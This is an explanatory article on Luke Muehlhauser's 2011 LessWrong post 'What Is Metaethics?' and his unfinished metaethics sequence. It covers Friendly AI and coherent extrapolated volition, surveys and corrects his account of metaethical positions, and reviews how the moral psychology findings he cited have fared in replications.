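# Luke Muehlhauser's "What Is Metaethics?" and the unfinished No-Nonsense Metaethics sequence

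## Why was the post written?

Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, published *What Is Metaethics?* on 25 April 2011 on LessWrong, a group blog about how to form truer beliefs and make better decisions. It was the second post in his series No-Nonsense Metaethics (LessWrong readers call such a series a sequence). The post briefly introduces metaethics, a branch of philosophy. Muehlhauser wrote it because he wanted to know what values people should give to an artificial intelligence that might end up deciding the future. He didn't mention that aim in the post, but he stated it in other posts and comments before and after it.

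Muehlhauser splits the study of ethics into three parts, as many philosophers do. Applied ethics covers particular questions, such as how we should treat animals. Normative ethics is the search for general principles that would settle those questions, and includes debates such as whether morality comes down to the greatest good for the greatest number. Metaethics is the study of what moral language means and whether there are any moral facts for it to describe. Someone can be certain that cruelty to animals is wrong, and have a principle that explains why, and still not know what sort of fact, if any, makes "cruelty is wrong" true.

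In early 2011 Muehlhauser had no academic post. He was a pastor's son from Minnesota who had lost his faith in 2007 and then built a large readership for a blog about arguments over the existence of God. Later that year he told MIRI (2011), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that he had studied psychology at university but learned faster alone, and that he interviewed philosophers and scientists on his podcast. He also said he could no longer trust his intuitions after finding out how confidently he had believed something false.

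MIRI was then called the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation in California. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had written the hundreds of articles that seeded LessWrong, partly because he wanted a community able to think clearly about Friendly AI, the institute's main problem.

### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his early design study, used "Friendly" to mean benevolent. Building such an AI is difficult because an AI pursues the goal it actually has, which may differ from the one its makers had in mind. In the MIRI interview, Muehlhauser gave the example of an AI with the goal of maximising pleasure. It might kill everyone by turning most of the Earth's resources into computers, then fill the solar system with tiny digital minds that run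 the single most pleasurable experience over and over. People value novelty and exploration as well as pleasure, but the AI's goal would include only pleasure.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI's makers shouldn't write down a list of values for it. He began with the example of Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it's there, but it's in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky called this deeper want for the diamond Fred's volition, and working it out means asking what Fred would choose if he knew more.

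Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to everyone at once. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought longer, were more the people they wish they were, and had developed together. The wish to be a better person matters because people have desires they would rather not have. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred but claims to be protecting others. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

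The word "coherent" refers to how the proposal handles disagreement between people. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote, since a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to block an outcome than to bring one about. If the wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely rather than guess. He later narrowed the proposal. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, CEV is too difficult for the first advanced AI but might suit the second.

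CEV rests on the metaethical view, set out on Arbital, that when a person asks what is right, they are asking, so far as the question means anything, what an idealised version of themselves would want. One LessWrong commenter worried that if human morality turned out to have no coherent extrapolation, this theory would leave the word "right" referring to nothing, though it surely ought to mean something even then. The answer on Arbital is that total incoherence would more likely be a sign of a bad method of extrapolation, since nearly everyone would presumably still want not to be killed. That is a sensible engineering reply, but it does less to address the philosophical worry about what "right" means, which would remain even if the AI behaved well.

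### The urgency argument

In an early 2011 LessWrong post, "The Urgent Meta-Ethics of Friendly Artificial Intelligence", Muehlhauser argued that metaethics was urgent. Many experts, he wrote, expected an intelligence explosion (a runaway growth in machine intelligence) within 50 to 200 years. If an AI is going to determine the future after that, someone has to decide what values it gets, including whether it should protect animals or increase the human population. Those are questions of applied ethics. An AI will also meet moral questions that nobody foresaw, so it needs general principles, which are the subject of normative ethics. Justifying one set of principles over another, he said, requires knowing what moral terms mean and whether moral facts exist, which are questions of metaethics. Philosophers had debated these questions for millennia without settling them, and he told them this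 was "Too slow!"

On CEV, Muehlhauser said he didn't know whether Yudkowsky's theory was wrong, and he counted Yudkowsky's endorsement of a view as real evidence for it. But he had found philosophers with doubts. Richard Chappell, then at Princeton, suspected that the theory relied on a semantic trick. It treats "right" as a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation, so what is right stays fixed even if people's values change. Muehlhauser also saw in the theory something like reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, which several philosophers who shared Yudkowsky's naturalism had attacked. He thought the stakes were too high to rely on one man's untested theory.

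The step from normative ethics to metaethics is the most open to doubt. One commenter said it wasn't obvious that anyone had to settle metaethics to get normative ethics right, and asked why Muehlhauser didn't simply call for more work on normative and applied questions. Another LessWrong reader compared ethics to mathematics, where philosophers disagree about what mathematical truth is but agree on which proofs are valid. Stephen Darwall lends academic support to the doubt in *Philosophical Ethics*, where he writes that philosophers often pursue the two subjects separately, and that non-cognitivists (who hold that moral convictions express attitudes that are neither true nor false) say their theory leaves normative ethics unchanged. But he adds that opponents of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, have often used a metaethical theory to support their case.

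The objection weakens Muehlhauser's claim that metaethical answers will "determine" the normative ones more than it weakens his practical point. CEV leaves most of normative ethics to the extrapolation, and whether that is reasonable depends on whether morality can be found by extrapolating human wishes. If moral facts hold regardless of what humans would want, an AI running CEV could miss them. Muehlhauser gave a milder account in the MIRI interview. He said that if moral facts exist, we would presumably want an AI to respect them, and if they don't, our moral attitudes are still part of what we value.

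### Fifteen years

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, and at first the two men misunderstood each other. Muehlhauser had asked whether an AI should take its aims from one species of primate, since the galaxy might hold five other intelligent species whose interests CEV ignored. He suggested that perhaps the AI should find all the "reasons for action" that exist and take account of every one. Yudkowsky asked what a reason for action was, and how a computer program would enumerate them all.

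Muehlhauser explained that philosophers use the phrase for anything that justifies an "ought". For example, a wish not to be run over is a reason to look before crossing the road. Some philosophers would also include divine commands or things that are valuable in themselves. Yudkowsky didn't find this helpful and repeated the question. Muehlhauser then conceded that the category was confused and said the only reasons he could make sense of were motives such as desires. He said a program could list those by studying the psychology and neuroscience of the creatures it met, but added that this was only an example and didn't reflect his own metaethics.

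It was a better answer than the first, since one can at least imagine a program that does it. But it leaves out the moral part, because a complete list of motives does not settle which of them an AI should act on. Yudkowsky raised the case of aliens, invented for one of his stories, who had evolved to eat babies. He guessed that many philosophers would deny that this gave anyone a reason to eat babies, and Muehlhauser agreed that the aliens' desire gave him no such reason.

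The famous fifteen-year target, which expired in early 2026, came from an exchange with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky said that he was wary of people who merely raise questions, and doubted that Muehlhauser was aggressive enough to have the correct answer on a sheet of paper after twenty years. Muehlhauser replied, "I want to solve these problems in 15 years, not 20." He pointed out that he had been a fundamentalist Christian three years earlier and had noticed the urgency of the problem only about six months before. In another comment he said that he thought the problems could be answered but didn't expect to have the solutions himself in fifteen years, largely because he doubted that anyone would pay his living expenses while he looked for them. Some readers found the target too slow. One saw no reason why a sufficiently clear thinker should need more than a month, and another guessed at one or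 two years.

Yudkowsky objected that the work was already done. The LessWrong Wiki's *Metaethics sequence* page lists 38 posts that he wrote on the subject, most of them between 20 June and 22 August 2008. He told Muehlhauser that metaethics is a matter of clearing up a confusion, and that people can stay confused for decades or get past it in seconds. He believed that he had cleared up this confusion and written down how. He also conceded that the sequence had partly failed, since only some readers, not including Muehlhauser, had understood it. He thought fifteen years was a sensible amount of time to spend solving a hard problem from scratch, but far too much to spend absorbing someone else's solution. In his view, the institute still needed to know how to get an extrapolated volition out of "the giant mess that is a human mind", which he classed as a moral question that presupposes good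 metaethics.

His concession strengthens Muehlhauser's case more than his confidence weakens it. If only some of the people who study a solution closely understand it, others can't easily check it, and Muehlhauser had asked for it to be checked.

He had meanwhile told a reader that he was making the metaethics of Friendly AI the central research programme of his career. In February 2011 he posted drafts of two parts of a book, *Ethics and Superintelligence*. He posted the first part on the 13th, a revision of it on the 22nd and the second part on the 23rd. All three drafts link to a LessWrong post on David Chalmers' paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", in which Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, took the prospect of superhuman AI seriously. The money problem also eased. After a commenter suggested that he apply, he became a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute,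 which hired him as a research fellow on 1 September 2011.

### What the sequence promised

By April, Muehlhauser had grown more optimistic. In *Heading Toward: No-Nonsense Metaethics*, the sequence's opening post, he recalled his prediction that metaethics could be solved in fifteen years and wrote that much of it could be solved now, depending on where one draws the boundary of the subject. He said the sequence would solve that part and make headway on the rest.

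He gave a list of problems that he would either solve or dissolve, meaning that he would show there was no real question left. It included:

- moral epistemology, or how anyone could know a moral truth, and what part intuition plays in it;
- the gap between "is" and "ought", the apparent impossibility of deriving a moral conclusion from facts alone;
- G. E. Moore's open question argument, which holds that whatever natural property someone equates with goodness, one can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good;
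- whether moral claims can be true or false at all, and whether any are true independently of opinion.

The first stage of the method was to "taboo" the disputed word, which on LessWrong means banning it and saying what one means in other words, until the philosophical question becomes a scientific one. In a simple example from Muehlhauser's later remarks to MIRI, "If you want Y, then you ought to do X" becomes "doing X will increase your chances of attaining Y". Many people will feel that something is now missing. The second stage addressed that feeling by asking what process in the brain makes a question still seem open once the facts are known. Muehlhauser expected readers to object that morality is different because it is fundamentally normative, and he promised to examine the source of that intuition too.

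To explain the timing, Muehlhauser pointed to the neuroscience of pleasure and desire, which he said had not existed two decades before, and to the detailed theories by which Peter Railton and Frank Jackson had tried to reduce moral facts to natural ones in the 1980s and 1990s. He credited much of the rest to Yudkowsky, whose views he thought similar to his own. He promised to cite the science and answer the traditional questions directly; Yudkowsky had done little of either. He called his position pluralistic moral reductionism and planned to end the sequence by explaining what it meant for Friendly AI. When a reader of a later progress report, *Metaethics: Where I'm Headed*, doubted that the posts would help him win at life, Muehlhauser answered that the metaethics sequence was for "hacking away at the edges of the Friendly AI problem".

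Readers of *Heading Toward* first asked Muehlhauser to summarize his position in advance. Yudkowsky hadn't given a summary in 2008, and one commenter thought a single technical paragraph would have helped. Muehlhauser hesitated because, he said, a bare list of claims sounds silly, whereas people who have followed the whole argument may find no step to reject. Several readers still wanted the summary so that they could decide whether to read on, and one noted that scientific papers have abstracts. Others preferred to see the reasoning first, or feared that a summary would start arguments before he had laid the groundwork. When someone asked how the new theory related to desirism, the moral theory he had defended until then, he replied that desirism was one possible reduction of moral terms and that the reader should wait for the sequence.

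Vladimir Nesov, a frequent and exacting commenter, had "a bad feeling about this". Pressed for a reason, he said that he couldn't see how the details of pleasure and desire in the brain could matter to the question, and that so many empirical facts might distract people from how to interpret them. Muehlhauser largely agreed, and said that he was using the neuroscience to illustrate what a moral reduction might look like. Nesov still expected the sequence to "go badly in some slightly subtle fashion" and to produce confusion, some debate and little new understanding, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

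Other readers had simpler questions. One asked what would count as solving metaethics and how anyone could tell that a solution was right. Another asked what the problems of metaethics were. Muehlhauser had joked that he would call the next post "What the hell is metaethics?" He published it as "What Is Metaethics?" and opened with the question of what exactly he thought he could solve.

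## What does the post say, and is it accurate?

Muehlhauser begins by separating ethics from the anthropology of morals. An anthropologist who reports that two cultures have different morals is describing what people think is right, which may not tell us whether anyone is behaving rightly. He then divides ethics into three parts and surveys the main positions in metaethics, giving most of them a sentence or two and almost none of the arguments for them. The survey is a fair guide to how philosophers sorted these views in the early 2000s, but it leaves out some popular views, and readers found a few errors in it. Of everything in the post, the list of psychology experiments has aged worst.

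### If "murder is wrong" states a fact

Muehlhauser's example is the sentence "Murder is wrong". Cognitivists think that a person who says this is trying to state a fact about murder, namely that it has the property of being wrong. On their view, moral judgements are beliefs, and moral sentences can be true or false. Cognitivists disagree with each other about whether any moral claims are true and, if some are, what makes them true.

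Error theorists think that "Murder is wrong" fails to state a fact, because nothing has the property of being wrong. Muehlhauser cites J. L. Mackie for this view and compares it to atheism. Atheists think believers mean to state facts about gods, but there are no gods. Mackie mainly argued that moral properties would be very strange. Merely noticing that an act was wrong would have to give you a reason not to do it, whatever you wanted, and nothing else in the world works like that.

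Muehlhauser writes that error theorists think all moral claims are false, but corrects this in a footnote, which says that an error theorist can accept "Murder is not wrong". One reader suspected a misprint for "can't", but the footnote is right. People who say that something isn't wrong usually mean that it's permissible, and the error theorist rejects that claim too, because permissibility is also a moral property. But the sentence can also mean only that murder lacks the property of wrongness. An error theorist accepts that, much as an atheist accepts that Zeus didn't send last night's storm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, the error theorist calls "Stealing is wrong" untrue rather than false. "Untrue" also covers the view that a sentence about a non-existent property is neither true nor false.

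The same reader wondered whether error theory belonged under cognitivism, since "Murder is wrong" might have no more content under error theory than "Murder is flibberty". But the classification depends on what speakers are trying to do. People who accused their neighbours of witchcraft were expressing beliefs, even though there were no witches.

Moral naturalists think that natural facts make "Murder is wrong" true. Muehlhauser names three main versions in a footnote:

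- Cornell realists, such as Nicholas Sturgeon, Richard Boyd and David Brink, treat wrongness as a natural property in its own right, which nobody needs to translate into non-moral terms.
- Peter Railton reduces moral facts to facts about people's interests. Roughly, murder is wrong because it would be irrational from a standpoint that counted everyone's interests equally.
- Frank Jackson starts from what people commonly believe about wrongness, for example that murder is a clear case of it and that it deserves blame. He identifies wrongness with whatever natural property best fits those beliefs once people have refined them.

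Muehlhauser took much of his classification from Miller's textbook *An Introduction to Contemporary Metaethics* (2003), which has a chapter on the main dispute over Cornell realism. Gilbert Harman had argued that moral facts explain nothing we observe, since we can use people's psychology and upbringing to explain why they judge a murder to be wrong, without supposing that it really is wrong. Sturgeon replied that we often use moral facts in explanations, as when we say a man killed because he was depraved. Harman's followers can answer that the man's particular desires and habits explain the killing just as well.

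Non-naturalists agree that murder has the property of being wrong but deny that this property is natural. On their view, a complete scientific description of a murder, including everyone's pain and reactions, would still leave out its wrongness. Muehlhauser cites G. E. Moore, John McDowell and David Wiggins. The label covers very different philosophers. The Wiggins essay he cites, for example, is titled "A Sensible Subjectivism".

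The line between these two camps depends on what "natural" means, and a reader asked what a natural fact was. Muehlhauser replied that the phrase "means different things to different people" and quoted several philosophers. Moore defined nature both as the subject matter of the natural sciences and psychology and as everything that exists in time. These definitions can conflict, since a god who acted in history would exist in time but not be studied by science. Another reader proposed starting with the causal laws of physics and chemistry and counting anything in the same network as natural. A third complained that Miller's definition left out some facts of logic that aren't magical, such as those that let identical decision-making programs coordinate. If right and wrong depend partly on such facts, the same theory could be naturalist on one definition and non-naturalist on another.

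The last cognitivist view in the survey is "weak cognitivism", which holds that our considered opinions determine the moral facts. Muehlhauser names no philosopher for it and refers readers to Miller, who calls such theories "best opinion" theories. The usual comparison is with colour. A tomato is red, roughly, because it looks red to normal people in good light, whereas a box would be square whatever anyone thought. A weak cognitivist thinks wrongness is like redness, so murder is wrong because good judges, thinking carefully, would judge it wrong. Miller concludes that moral qualities don't depend on judgement in this way. One difficulty is saying who counts as a good judge of morals without using moral words.

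### If it doesn't

Non-cognitivists think that "Murder is wrong" mainly does something other than state a fact. In 1936, A. J. Ayer argued that it expresses an emotion, a view called emotivism. Muehlhauser renders this as "Murder? Yuck!" Ayer was a logical positivist, so he held that a meaningful statement must be either testable by observation or true by definition. Moral claims seemed to be neither, and emotivism let him explain why people make them anyway.

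One reader objected that "Ew, murder" expresses the belief that murder is icky. Another pointed out that people argue about disgust and can sensibly ask, "What's yucky about that?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* gives the standard reply, that expressing an attitude differs from saying that one has it. A football fan can say "I disapprove of the referee", which is true or false, or can just boo. Emotivists think that moral language is like booing. The view that "Murder is wrong" means "I disapprove of murder" is a form of subjectivism, and it is cognitivist because it treats the sentence as a claim about the speaker. Muehlhauser leaves this view out, which may be why the first reader confused it with emotivism.

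Prescriptivists think the sentence is closer to the command "Don't murder!" Muehlhauser cites Rudolf Carnap and R. M. Hare together, but his description fits only Carnap, who held that "Killing is evil" meant the same as "Do not kill". Carnap concluded that there could be no moral knowledge and no moral error. Hare wanted to show that people can reason about morality, so he argued that moral commands are universal. If I call a murder wrong, I prescribe against every relevantly similar act, including any of my own, so I can't consistently make an exception for myself.

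According to Allan Gibbard's norm expressivism, the sentence expresses acceptance of norms. In his 1990 book, Gibbard argues that calling an act rational expresses acceptance of a system of norms that permits it. Murder is wrong, roughly, if it makes sense for a murderer to feel guilty and for others to feel resentment. Saying that these feelings make sense is a judgement of rationality, so calling murder wrong also expresses acceptance of norms. Gibbard later replaced acceptance of norms with a state more like planning.

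The last non-cognitivist view Muehlhauser describes is Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism. He writes that, on this view, moral judgements express dispositions to form sentiments of approval or disapproval. He leaves out the feature that gives the theory its name, which is Blackburn's attempt to explain why people are entitled to talk as if there were moral truths even though moral judgements express attitudes.

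This project led to a reader's most important correction. Muehlhauser originally wrote that non-cognitivists think moral discourse is not truth-apt. The reader replied that this was right about the early emotivists but wrong about modern expressivists, many of whom accept a minimal theory of truth. On that theory, "It's true that murder is wrong" adds nothing to "Murder is wrong", so anyone willing to say that murder is wrong can also say that it's true, even if they think both sentences express disapproval. The published text now says that non-cognitivists "tend to think" moral discourse is not truth-apt. Muehlhauser doesn't explain the change, which makes the sentence accurate but removes his simple test for telling cognitivists from non-cognitivists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many non-cognitivists now deny only that moral claims are true in a more robust sense.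 The reader suggested that expressivists are still distinctive because they explain moral thought by the attitudes people have, rather than by what those attitudes are about.

A newcomer wouldn't learn from the survey why philosophers find non-cognitivism difficult to defend. The best-known objection, the Frege–Geach problem, concerns sentences such as "If murder is wrong, then paying someone to murder is wrong." A person can say this without disapproving of murder, so "murder is wrong" can't be expressing disapproval there. Yet it seems to mean the same as it does alone. Otherwise, nobody could combine the conditional with "Murder is wrong" to conclude that paying someone to murder is wrong. Miller discusses the problem in his chapters on Ayer, Blackburn and Gibbard, who each need to solve it.

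### Motivation and knowledge

Muehlhauser next discusses whether moral judgements necessarily motivate people. Motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges murder to be wrong has at least some motivation not to murder, although fear or greed may outweigh it. Externalists think that a person could sincerely make that judgement and have no such motivation. A separate debate is about where motivation comes from. On the Humean theory, motivation requires both a belief and a desire. For example, I go to the fridge because I want a beer and believe there is one inside. Anti-Humeans think that some beliefs can motivate on their own.

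He lists these as two debates in moral psychology and doesn't connect them to the choice between cognitivism and non-cognitivism. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates three claims from his 1994 book that each look plausible but seem inconsistent together: (1) moral judgements express beliefs about objective facts, (2) people who judge an act to be right are, other things being equal, motivated to do it, and (3) motivation requires a desire as well as a belief. If all three were true, it's hard to see how a belief about right and wrong could reliably motivate anyone. Ayer rejected the first claim, Philippa Foot the second and McDowell the third. The second claim, internalism, is therefore a common reason for becoming a non-cognitivist, since attitudes such as disapproval motivate people in a way that beliefs alone may not.

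Each position also needs an answer to how anyone could know that murder is wrong. Muehlhauser writes that error theorists and non-cognitivists think there are no moral facts to know. Non-naturalists tend to rely on intuition, which "somehow" has access to non-natural facts, and naturalists tend to think that science can find the moral facts. He gives no answer for weak cognitivists, who would presumably work out what good judges would conclude.

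The post's line on naturalism is too simple. Science can measure how much suffering an act causes, but someone must first show that wrongness has anything to do with suffering. Jackson thinks this takes an analysis of moral concepts, which goes beyond "simply" doing science. The word "somehow" is fairer to Moore, but a little unfair to McDowell, who compares moral knowledge to a sensitivity that people acquire through upbringing.

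### The lost flowchart

Muehlhauser ended the post with a flowchart adapted from Miller. In 2019 a reader reported that the image was missing, but the comments preserve parts of it. The first question was whether moral judgements express beliefs, with emotivism on the "no" side. Another was whether those beliefs concern facts that depend on something other than human opinion. A "no" there presumably led to weak cognitivism. Muehlhauser told readers who didn't understand the bottom fork to read Miller's ninth chapter or not to worry about it. That chapter covers Railton's theory and Jackson's kind of functionalism, so the fork probably separated varieties of naturalism.

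One reader noticed that "moral realism" appeared often in the bibliography but never in the main text, and asked whether it meant every view below the "yes" to the question about human opinion. That definition may be too broad. Miller classes error theory as "strong cognitivism without moral realism", so if Muehlhauser placed Mackie's error theory below that "yes", the branch included at least one view that isn't realist.

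Koutoufaris-Malandrinos (2018), in *ΣΤΟΙΧΕΙΑ ΜΕΤΑΗΘΙΚΗΣ* ("Elements of Metaethics"), based a similar chart on the second edition of Miller's book and two other sources. To reach realism on the chart, a reader must agree that moral judgements describe something, that some are true, and that their truth doesn't depend on what people believe, or on thought at all. He warns that many theories are hybrids and that philosophers tend to dislike the labels their colleagues give them.

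### Missing views and the PhilPapers figures

The post's omissions include hybrid theories. A reader asked how neat the division between cognitivists and non-cognitivists was, and some philosophers do combine the two views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hybrid expressivist may say that "Lying is wrong" both attributes a property to lying and expresses disapproval of that property.

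Muehlhauser asks whether morality is relative or absolute but never describes relativism, the view that murder is wrong only relative to some moral framework. He also omits divine command theory, the view that murder is wrong because God forbids it, though a 2007 overview in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists supernaturalism beside naturalism and non-naturalism in its contents. He leaves out fictionalists, who treat morality as a useful story, but textbooks of the time also gave them less space. Miller (2013) added major new sections on them to *Contemporary Metaethics*.

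The post also leaves out ideal observer theory, which says, roughly, that murder is wrong because a fully informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it. LessWrong readers had particular reason to know about this view, because it is close to Yudkowsky's account of "right" in terms of what an idealised version of the speaker would want.

The largest omission by number of supporters is constructivism. Constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard think that moral truths come from the standpoint of people reasoning about how to act, and aren't there waiting for anyone to discover them. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers about their views. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these figures for the people who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

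| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Moral realism or anti-realism? | Realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% |
| Cognitivism or non-cognitivism? | Cognitivism 69.3%, non-cognitivism 20.7% |
| Internalism or externalism about moral motivation? | Internalism 41.0%, externalism 39.3% |
| Which theory of morality? | Naturalist realism 31.6%, non-naturalism 26.6%, constructivism 20.8%, expressivism 10.6%, error theory 5.3% |

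Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about 1,000 of them answered the last question. Constructivism had about twice as much support as expressivism, yet Muehlhauser describes four kinds of non-cognitivism and doesn't mention constructivism. The philosophers were almost evenly split on motivation, and PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* lists a further 11.7% as agnostic or undecided. The majority for realism means a reader shouldn't take the number of non-cognitivist theories in his post as a sign of their popularity, though it doesn't make realism true.

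### The psychology experiments

Muehlhauser also lists six "surprising and famous" findings about how people make moral judgements. The first is the best supported. Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring about its side effects. Of those told that the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, while only 23% of those told that it helped the environment said he had helped intentionally. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, found a bigger difference than Knobe had (1.75 standard deviations, against 1.45).

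The claim about smells is much weaker. Schnall and colleagues asked people to judge moral cases near a hidden dose of fart spray, and those who smelled it judged more harshly. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies of disgust and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared once they corrected for publication bias. Muehlhauser's other source, Baron and Thomley, doesn't fit the claim. Its title mentions the effects of pleasant fragrances on "Task Performance and Helping", but not moral judgement.

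Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region that helps people think about what others believe and intend. Their volunteers then judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently. The two experiments had only about 20 volunteers in total, so the post's phrase "greatly affected" is too strong. A commenter called Perplexed objected that "pointing magnets" at the brain suggested static magnets and sounded like 19th-century pseudo-science, but Muehlhauser kept the phrase.

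Jonathan Haidt's "moral dumbfounding" came from interviews about cases such as a brother and sister who have safe, secret sex. People kept calling it wrong after running out of reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many people didn't believe the sex was harmless. After they allowed for this, their estimated rate of dumbfounding wasn't significantly different from zero.

Joshua Greene linked utilitarian judgements, such as sacrificing one person to save five, to slow reasoning, and refusals to make such sacrifices to quick emotion. Bago and De Neys (2019) made people answer quickly while memorising a pattern, then let them reconsider. Most who ended with the utilitarian answer had given it at the start, which is evidence against the idea that it takes slow reasoning. Perplexed also objected to Muehlhauser's contrast between a "recently-evolved neocortex" and "older 'chimp' brains",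 since chimpanzees have a neocortex too. Muehlhauser changed the second phrase to "evolutionarily older parts of our brains". This is still misleading, because some of the regions that Greene linked to emotional judgements are in the neocortex.

Finally, Zhong and colleagues found that people who had cleaned their hands judged moral issues more harshly. Another team had reported in 2008 that cleanliness made judgements milder. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated that team's two experiments with larger samples and found effects of −0.01 and 0.01 standard deviations, compared with −0.60 and −0.85 in the originals. They didn't repeat Zhong's experiments, but their results give little reason to expect a strong effect in either direction.

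## What theory was the sequence building, and why did it stop?

Muehlhauser set out his own theory in the two posts that followed the survey. *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory* (16 May 2011) argues that philosophers waste much of their effort looking for the one correct definition of words such as "right". *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (1 June) proposes instead that they ask what a speaker means by the word and then answer the question in that sense. He admitted that this did not address the hardest part of the problem and promised to deal with it in the next few posts, but he did not do so until 2017.

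### The tree in the forest

In Muehlhauser's version of the old puzzle, Albert and Barry argue about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert says that of course it does, because every falling tree he has listened to made one. Barry asks how something can be a sound if no one hears it. They agree that the air vibrated and that nobody had an auditory experience. But Albert uses "sound" for the vibrations and Barry uses it for the experience, so their disagreement ends once they explain what they mean.

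Albert and Barry could keep arguing anyway. Albert might point out that a microphone can record a sound in an empty room, and that the resulting "sound file" stores a pattern of vibrations. Barry might imagine aliens who can't detect vibrations but still hear sounds in their heads, and conclude that the concept of sound doesn't require vibrations. Philosophers call this conceptual analysis. They look for necessary and sufficient conditions that capture people's intuitions about a concept, and test each proposal against imagined cases. Muehlhauser thought a large part of moral philosophy was conceptual analysis.

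Muehlhauser's main real example comes from Timothy Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire*. Schroeder argues against the theory that desiring something means being disposed to act to get it, and by Muehlhauser's count, seven of his eight objections appeal to intuitions about the word "desire". In one, Schroeder asks readers to imagine creatures that have desires about the weather but no disposition to do anything about it. If such creatures seem possible, the theory is supposed to be wrong. Muehlhauser would rather drop the word and ask what goes on in brains.

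Muehlhauser doubted that such debates could end, because people learn a word from different experiences and so have different intuitions about it. Even a definition that satisfied everyone might be less useful than one chosen for a purpose. When the International Astronomical Union defined "planet" in 2006, it relied on modern astronomy rather than on what most people had in mind. But he didn't think a word could be given just any meaning. If he lectured on income and happiness and called the result his theory of the atom, the audience could fairly complain. He also accepted that a judge who has to decide whether a ban on vehicles covers roller skates must analyse the word "vehicle".

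He listed eleven definitions of "morally good", including what produces the most pleasure for the most people, what accords with God's will and what resists entropy for as long as possible. He saw little hope of finding the real meaning by surveying people, since they often can't say what they mean by moral words. They also use these words to persuade, so they have a motive to resist attempts to dissolve a moral debate.

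Frank Jackson, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, still had a good reason for wanting a shared definition. Tom can define a right action as one that God wills, and Jack can define it as one that maximises pleasure. But anyone who wants to address other people's concerns, Jackson wrote, "had better mean what they mean", so his theory starts from common beliefs about morality. Muehlhauser replied that people are confused about which of these beliefs matter and how much, so the debate will never end. He may be right, but it doesn't follow that people who argue about morality have no common subject. Unlike Albert and Barry, who lose nothing by giving up the word "sound", two people deciding whether to switch off a relative's life support still have that decision to make after giving up the word "right".

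### Asking what the speaker means

*Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* applies the treatment of "sound" to morality. Muehlhauser invents an "austere metaethicist" who answers a moral question only after the asker defines its moral word. He then imagines this character talking to three real thinkers.

The neuroscientist Sam Harris asks whether religious totalitarianism or the Northern European welfare state is better. By "better" he means that it tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. The austere metaethicist answers that, on the evidence, the welfare state is more likely to do so. Peter Railton asks whether capitalism is the best economic system. By "best" he means the one that a fully informed and perfectly rational agent would approve of if it wanted the most good for everybody and counted all interests equally. The austere metaethicist answers that such an agent probably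 wouldn't approve of capitalism, though Muehlhauser gives no evidence for this. The theologian William Lane Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities, and by "ought" he means that a just and loving God would approve. The austere metaethicist answers that there are no gods, so Craig's definition doesn't connect to reality.

Harris and Railton both get an answer without anyone settling which of them uses moral words correctly. Craig gets none because his definition refers to something Muehlhauser thinks doesn't exist. So a pluralist about moral meanings can still reject some of them.

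Muehlhauser treats the word "objective" in the same way. Craig says only God can make morality objective, and on a single page he uses the word to mean both "independent of people's opinions" and "independent of human opinion". God is a person but isn't human, so a morality based on God's approval is objective only in the second sense. By that standard, a morality based on the preferences of Washoe, a chimpanzee, would be objective too. Harris's theory doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, since torture would still reduce well-being if everyone believed otherwise. But it does depend on minds, because there would be no well-being without them.

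### Moore, Hume and realism

Moore's open question argument gets two replies. The austere reply is that if Harris has said that "good" will mean "maximises well-being" for the length of the conversation, then asking whether maximising well-being is really good is out of place, because he has already said what he means. But Moore wasn't asking about words that people define for a single conversation. A reader who believed in irreducible moral facts pointed out that such realists aren't debating definitions either. They want to know whether well-being is what matters, and Harris's definition can't settle that.

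Muehlhauser took the other reply from Yudkowsky, and it does address Moore. On this account, people use "good" to mean an enormously complicated function that they can't see by looking inward. Any short definition leaves something out, so the question always feels open, even though a complete definition exists. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain the feeling without appealing to anything non-natural. One reader called it the weakest part of the argument and asked why anybody should believe in such a complicated function when a simpler one might explain the same facts.

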